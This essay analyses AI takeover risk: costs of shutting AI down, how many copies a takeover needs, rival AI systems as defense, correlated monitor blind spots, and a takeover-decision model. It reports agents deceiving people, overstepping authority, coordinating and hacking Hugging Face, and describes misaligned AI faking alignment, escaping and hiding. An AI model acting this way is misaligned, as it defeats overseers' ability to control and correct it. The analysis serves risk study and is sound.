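*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay from August 2025, objects that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The officials and executives in charge of AI are also few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The essay therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. It guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

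Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that formal power can become empty. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say over how much they collect or how the money is spent. Another commenter pointed out that English kings lost their power through rebellions, one of which led to Charles I's execution, so their history looks more like an ordinary takeover. That is a fair correction about how the kings lost power, but the British case still shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

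The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans were ever in control. Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that nobody had to be in charge, because institutions that treated people badly enough lost their cooperation and broke down, a limit that AI could remove.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that speed the process up but leave out those that would slow it down. The Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the skilled workers whose jobs AI threatens may be better at organizing. The European Union's labor protections could also soften the shock there. But he also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defense. Wider use of AI could therefore produce both more opponents of AI and more people who would fight to keep it on.

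These objections make it less likely that everyone loses power, but they have little effect on premise 6. If a few owners and officials run an economy that no longer needs most workers, hostile AI systems have far fewer people to deceive or replace.

### What AI systems still need from people

AI systems also depend on people. People build and repair the power stations, mine the metals and run the chip factories, so AI systems that wrecked the economy would damage their own supply of electricity and chips.

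How much protection this gives depends on which supply is cut off. Most existing chips would keep working for several years after deliveries stopped, so AI systems that lost the chip factories would see their computing capacity fall only slowly. Without electricity they would stop at once, except at sites with their own generators and fuel.

Capable AI systems would therefore have good reason to keep the economy running until robots could do the physical work. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad estimated that human extinction was 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult, but he thought an irrecoverable loss of control could come within one to five years. AI systems that controlled enough money and offices could go on paying people to run the power stations, and most of those people might not know whom they were really working for. So the need for human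 labor protects better against sudden destruction than against a quiet loss of control.

### Backups and lost skills

Hospitals and banks have good reason to keep backups for systems they can't do without. For many companies, the obvious backup for one AI model is a rival's model, but competing models can go down at the same time. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had confirmed outages, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (2026). The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini. Anthropic took almost three hours to fix its problem and OpenAI just over two, and the outages overlapped for about an hour and a half.

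Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world didn't stop. This is some evidence that economies don't yet rely heavily on AI, but it is limited because most office work can wait for an afternoon.

Smaller disruptions have become common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by Ookla, which tracks complaints about online services. Ookla counted the days on which one of four AI services drew more than ten times its median number of US complaints for the whole period. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them at Claude. Part of the increase probably reflects growth in users, since the median was not adjusted for it. Frequent short failures may be useful, because they give companies a reason to keep other ways of working.

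If AI is switched off, the last backup is people who can still do the job. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organizations that replace workers with AI get immediate savings by using up the human skills that keep complex systems running. Kulveit and colleagues expect these skills to start declining even before AI can do the work, because people have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take.

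MIRI describes how dependence makes AI harder to remove. If AI helps a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it would mean 100 more deaths a week. Even a brief shutdown can meet resistance. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary minute of dimmed lights.

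### A week without AI

Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods and services a week, and its government considers switching off all general-purpose AI for a week because it suspects some systems are preparing a takeover. The direct loss is found, as before, by multiplying the three shares in the table. The shallow column uses the earlier illustration based on EU adoption in 2025, and the numbers in the deep column are invented.

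| | Shallow embedding | Deep embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 20% | 90% |
| Share of their work that AI does | 15% | 60% |
| Share of that work that would stop | 33% | 80% |
| Loss in one week | $1 billion | $43 billion |

Deep embedding makes the week 43 times as expensive, before counting deaths in hospitals or firms that stop because their suppliers have stopped. If L is the damage that switching off would prevent and C is its cost, the government should act when the probability that the danger is real exceeds

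C ÷ L.

Officials who expect an ordinary incident costing $200 billion would switch AI off at a probability of 0.5% under shallow embedding, but only at about 22% under deep embedding. If AI systems could keep official suspicion down to 10%, the threat to switch them off would be credible only in the country with shallow embedding.

The result changes if officials take the risk of takeover seriously. Suppose they value continued human control at $100 trillion, about 20 years of the country's output. Then even under deep embedding, they should switch AI off for a week if the probability of takeover is only 0.04%. The decision therefore depends largely on whether leaders believe in the danger, and MIRI expects them to disagree about that until it is too late.

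A week-long shutdown might also be too short, because if nobody could trust the models afterward, the country might have to manage without them for a year. Under deep embedding, this would cost up to $2.2 trillion, and the probability needed to justify it would rise to about 2%, even at the $100 trillion valuation. Firms would reduce the loss by finding other ways to work, but this would be slow if few people remembered how to work without the models.

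Backups could restore much of the credibility of a threat to switch AI off. If firms with deeply embedded AI kept enough trained people and older software that only 20% of AI's work stopped, a week-long shutdown would cost $11 billion instead of $43 billion. Officials could then justify a shutdown if they saw about a 5% chance of a $200 billion incident. But firms would have to pay spare staff every week, and competitors without them could charge less, so few firms are likely to keep this much in reserve unless the law requires it.

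## Number of copies, rivalry between AI systems, and learning from failures

Premise 5 of the demand argument is that an AI takeover would require a very large fleet of copies. If that is true, a government could prevent a takeover by shutting down only part of the fleet. A shortage of paying customers offers little protection if a small fleet could take over.

### A world with few AI systems

Karnofsky thinks a world with few AI systems could be more dangerous than one with many. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines people deliberately restricting human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. The researcher Carl Shulman describes the result as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single AI that escaped its developer's control could make a few copies of itself and recruit human allies, who would rent more servers with the money it earned. To outsiders,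 the operation might look like an ordinary trading firm. In a world already full of AI systems, the escaped AI would have to compete with them for servers.

This scenario starts with one copy but ends with a huge number, so it still needs many chips. It is a good reason to doubt that takeover must begin with a large population of AI systems, but a weaker reason to think takeover could succeed in a world with little hardware. A bust in AI spending could leave tens of millions of chips cheap and partly idle, which would create the conditions Karnofsky describes.

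*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an essay on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that the number of copies would not be an obstacle for long. A developer can copy a trained model onto every suitable machine it has. The essay estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. It expects that once AI systems could take over with a million instances, they would soon have that many. New chips alone could supply this fivefold increase in about two years at the recent rate of growth, and reassigning existing chips would be faster.

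A more extreme possibility is superintelligence that needs hardly any hardware. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team's system improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes finds this much more plausible than most AI safety researchers do, and acknowledges that some of them think events have already ruled it out. If he is right, premise 5 is false. The leading models of 2026 run on racks of expensive chips, which is some evidence against him, though a different kind of AI might not need them.

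### Why a few copies might not be enough

Taking over the world would involve a lot of physical work, and a few copies would have very little computing power compared with everyone else. They would also face other AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) that the first superintelligent system would arrive in a world that already had slightly weaker ones, which people could have used to improve computer security and monitor newer models. He isn't sure how much of an advantage one superintelligent system would have over many fast copies of systems only somewhat better than people.

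In early 2026, small groups of agents probably could not have lasted long on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that to change as models improved, and models have improved a great deal since.

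Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, offer a simple model in which the number of copies can be decisive. In each period, a group of N hostile copies tries to add to its numbers and succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new copies for each existing one, while a share μ of the group is lost, for example because defenders shut copies down. On average, the group grows if

p(N) > μ ÷ κ.

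If every copy works alone, the chance of success doesn't depend on N, so a million copies of a weak model would die out just as ten would. If the copies work together, a larger group succeeds more often. There is then a critical size, above which the group grows and below which it shrinks:

critical size = n × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

Here p is the success rate of a test group of n copies, and β measures how much a group gains from being larger. The top row of the table is Crawley and Tanaka's example, with n = 16 and β = 0.035. Each other row changes one number.

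| Case | Success rate of 16 copies | Success rate needed to grow | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10% | 20% | 463 |
| Losses rise by half | 10% | 30% | About 21,000 |
| More capable copies | 15% | 20% | About 90 |

These invented numbers show how sensitive the critical size is to losses and ability, but not how large a real group would need to be. Increasing losses by half raises the critical size about 45-fold, while a modest gain in ability cuts it by 80%. Premise 5 could therefore be true of one AI model and false of its successor on the same chips. The calculation also assumes that a larger group is no easier to detect and never runs out of computers, which makes growth look easier than it might be.

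### Rival systems as a defense

A commercial fleet has many owners and runs models from several developers. Some of these models protect computer networks or watch other AI systems. If one developer's model turned against people, models from other developers might help stop it.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which AI experts and former officials played out a scenario based on *AI 2027*. An AI openly went rogue, and the players unplugged AI servers around the world but still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then the rogue system was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

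An exercise like this mostly reflects its participants' assumptions. But it does suggest another drawback of a general shutdown: a country loses the AI systems that defend it as well as those that do its work. Shutting down only one developer's models would avoid this, provided the country had other models it could trust.

The essay also discusses Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which is that AI systems loyal to people could compete for power as effectively as rogue ones. If so, the outcome depends on what share of the fleet each side has. A million rogue copies would be 10% of a fleet of 10 million, but 0.3% of a fleet of 317 million. A large commercial fleet would then protect people, as long as most of it stayed loyal. But the loyal systems might have to act faster than anyone could supervise, so people could end up handing these systems much of the power they were trying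 to keep.

Karnofsky doubts that dividing AI among many companies and governments would help. If the systems' goals differ from people's and they are willing to work together, the danger depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with people, so a larger fleet is worse.

Rivalry might help people a little even if none of the systems were loyal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a hostile AI, too powerful to punish, that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. People would already have lost control in this scenario, but competition with other AIs for what people produce can restrain the AI. Even without rivals, it has a reason to leave people with more than they need to survive, because taking too much would make them less productive and leave less to take later. This argument depends on people still producing something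 the AI wants, and Kulveit and colleagues expect human work to lose much of its value.

### How different the rival models are

The AI market has few independent suppliers at the top. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that a few organizations, led by a small number of people, develop all frontier AI. In August 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was about a third of the nearly $200 billion generative AI market, and OpenAI's was about a fifth. Revenue shares undercount open models, because users can run many copies of them for little money. But revenue shares may also hide some of the concentration, because other companies resell the leading developers' models inside their own products, so a firm that buys AI products from three suppliers may be running the same model in all three.

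All copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to have the same flaws. Carlsmith expects the copies to be highly correlated in whether they remain loyal. He thinks some correlation probably extends to later generations and to models that other companies train in similar ways.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly all pairs of models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and that the overlap was greater for more accurate models. Counting providers or model families can therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

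This matters for defense because similar models now write software, protect it and test it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

If five AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, all five will miss only one dangerous action in 100,000. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 5% of dangerous actions will get past all five, and a sixth monitor with the same blind spot wouldn't catch them.

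Some evidence for shared flaws is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. But it measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so a surprising event pushes every model's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors. Models that make the same mistakes may still have different goals, so none of these studies shows that they would turn against people together.

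*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains that shared errors can spread through connected institutions without any AI directing the process, and that coordination between AI systems can strengthen oversight as well as amplify harm.

### Whether AI systems would cooperate with one another

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether AI models act as though other models' welfare matters. They put models from five developers into seven kinds of work situation. In one, an agent had filled a shared queue with its own computing jobs, and a second agent couldn't make progress unless the first gave up some places. In another, an agent managed a subordinate that was getting hostile comments on its code.

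The models often behaved considerately. Claude and Gemini favored models from their own family, while Grok treated other copies of Grok worse than rival models. Averaged across situations, these differences reached 13 percentage points. Favoritism could be a problem for a company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another, but Cassel and colleagues stress that nobody has established a link between favoritism and collusion in current models. Agents that couldn't get a place in the queue also occasionally tried to deceive the agent ahead of them, but that agent usually recognized the deception.

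METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that many supposedly separate OpenAI agents had coordinated during an evaluation. These copies served no paying customer, so demand limited their number only indirectly, through the company's budget. Because they all came from one developer, the finding is better evidence about copies with the same owner than about models from rival companies.

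Cooperation between rival AI systems needs more explanation. Carlsmith asks why they would be able to coordinate, why it would be in their interest, and why they wouldn't make a deal that left people with a real share of power. But people could also lose without any coordination between the systems. If one company's model went rogue and people turned to a second company's model for help, the second might go rogue too, for separate reasons. More time between the two failures would give people a better chance of fixing the first before the second happened.

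### What wide use teaches

Commercial use gives rare failures many chances to appear. If a model fails dangerously once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while 10 million tasks will almost certainly reveal it. Insurers need records of losses to set prices, and lawmakers and engineers need cases to learn from. A country that has used AI widely for years should have more of these records and cases than one where AI arrives suddenly.

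People have already learned about how agents behave from ordinary failures. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Companies can also learn from copies that serve no customers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after the incident METR investigated, OpenAI began monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took a week or more after the trouble began to work out that the agents were its own. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem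 is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

We can learn little from experience with an AI that behaves well until it can win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a misaligned AI could fake good behavior during training and afterward, and might have made many copies of itself by the time anyone found out. Ten million successful tasks would not reveal that such a system is misaligned, because it has no reason to fail yet. Karnofsky compares this to a civil war, in which rebels mostly avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail, but a country can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

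A large number of copies would make such patience harder to maintain. If each of a million copies had a 1 in 100,000 chance of acting too soon in a given year, about ten would do so. But people would still have to recognize those cases as warnings. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents that don't persuade the world to stop using AI.

Commercial pressure can also shorten the time available to learn from failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that competition pushes developers to release systems before testing them adequately. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of copies gradually in controlled settings, because a small group of copies may not show what a large group can do. A company with customers waiting has reason instead to run as many copies of a new model as its chips allow.

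### What an AI would gain by continuing to cooperate

Access and rivalry affect whether a takeover could succeed. Whether an AI would attempt one also depends on what it could get by other means. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, breaks this choice into five factors:

- **Satisfaction (S)** is the value the AI places on its best option that doesn't involve a takeover.
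- **Ambition (A)** is the value it places on the world it would control after succeeding.
- **Inhibition (I)** is how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- **Success probability (p)** is its estimate of the chance that a takeover would work.
- **Aversion to failure** is how much it dislikes trying and failing, an outcome with value F.

If these factors combine in the simplest way, the AI attempts a takeover when

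p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S.

An embedded AI's access to money and machinery raises its chance of a successful takeover, while rival systems and AI defenses lower it. An AI that already has plenty of resources and useful work may also have more to gain from continuing to cooperate. The table uses invented values, with A at 100, I at 10 and F at zero.

| Situation | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed | Actual chance | Attempts takeover? |
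|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little embedding | 20 | 22% | 5% | No |
| Deep embedding, good AI defenses | 40 | 44% | 30% | No |
| Deep embedding, defenses with a shared flaw | 40 | 44% | 60% | Yes |
| Deep embedding, nothing to gain from cooperating | 0 | Above zero | 30% | Yes |

Deep embedding makes an attempt more likely to succeed in every case here, but the AI still holds back when the defenses are good and cooperation is worth enough. The last row represents an objection in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. The commenter guesses that a misaligned AI would value its best peaceful option at very close to zero. Only a dislike of failure, or of the methods involved, could then restrain it. If it valued failure at −10 instead of zero, it would need at least a 10% chance of success to make an attempt.

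Needing allies can also make takeover less attractive. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that an AI working with others whose values differ from its own can expect a smaller share of the resulting power. If four rival systems split the 100 equally, each would get 25, or 15 after subtracting its inhibitions. That is less than the value of cooperating even with little embedding, so none would join, even if success were certain. Copies of one model may not face this problem, because they probably share the same goals, although each copy could want power only for itself. A market with many different models is therefore safer in this respect than an equally large one that runs mostly on one model.

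In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett emphasizes that taking over by violence or other unlawful means has drawbacks for an AI. If the economy relies on the AI, it may be able to gain power more easily by earning money and influence lawfully. That option makes a violent takeover less likely, but it could also lead to the gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

These factors matter most while takeover is difficult. Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments for AI risk assume an AI so capable that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a method it didn't object to. In the table's terms, p would be close to 100% and I close to zero, so cooperation would have to be worth nearly 100 to the AI, about as much as controlling the world.
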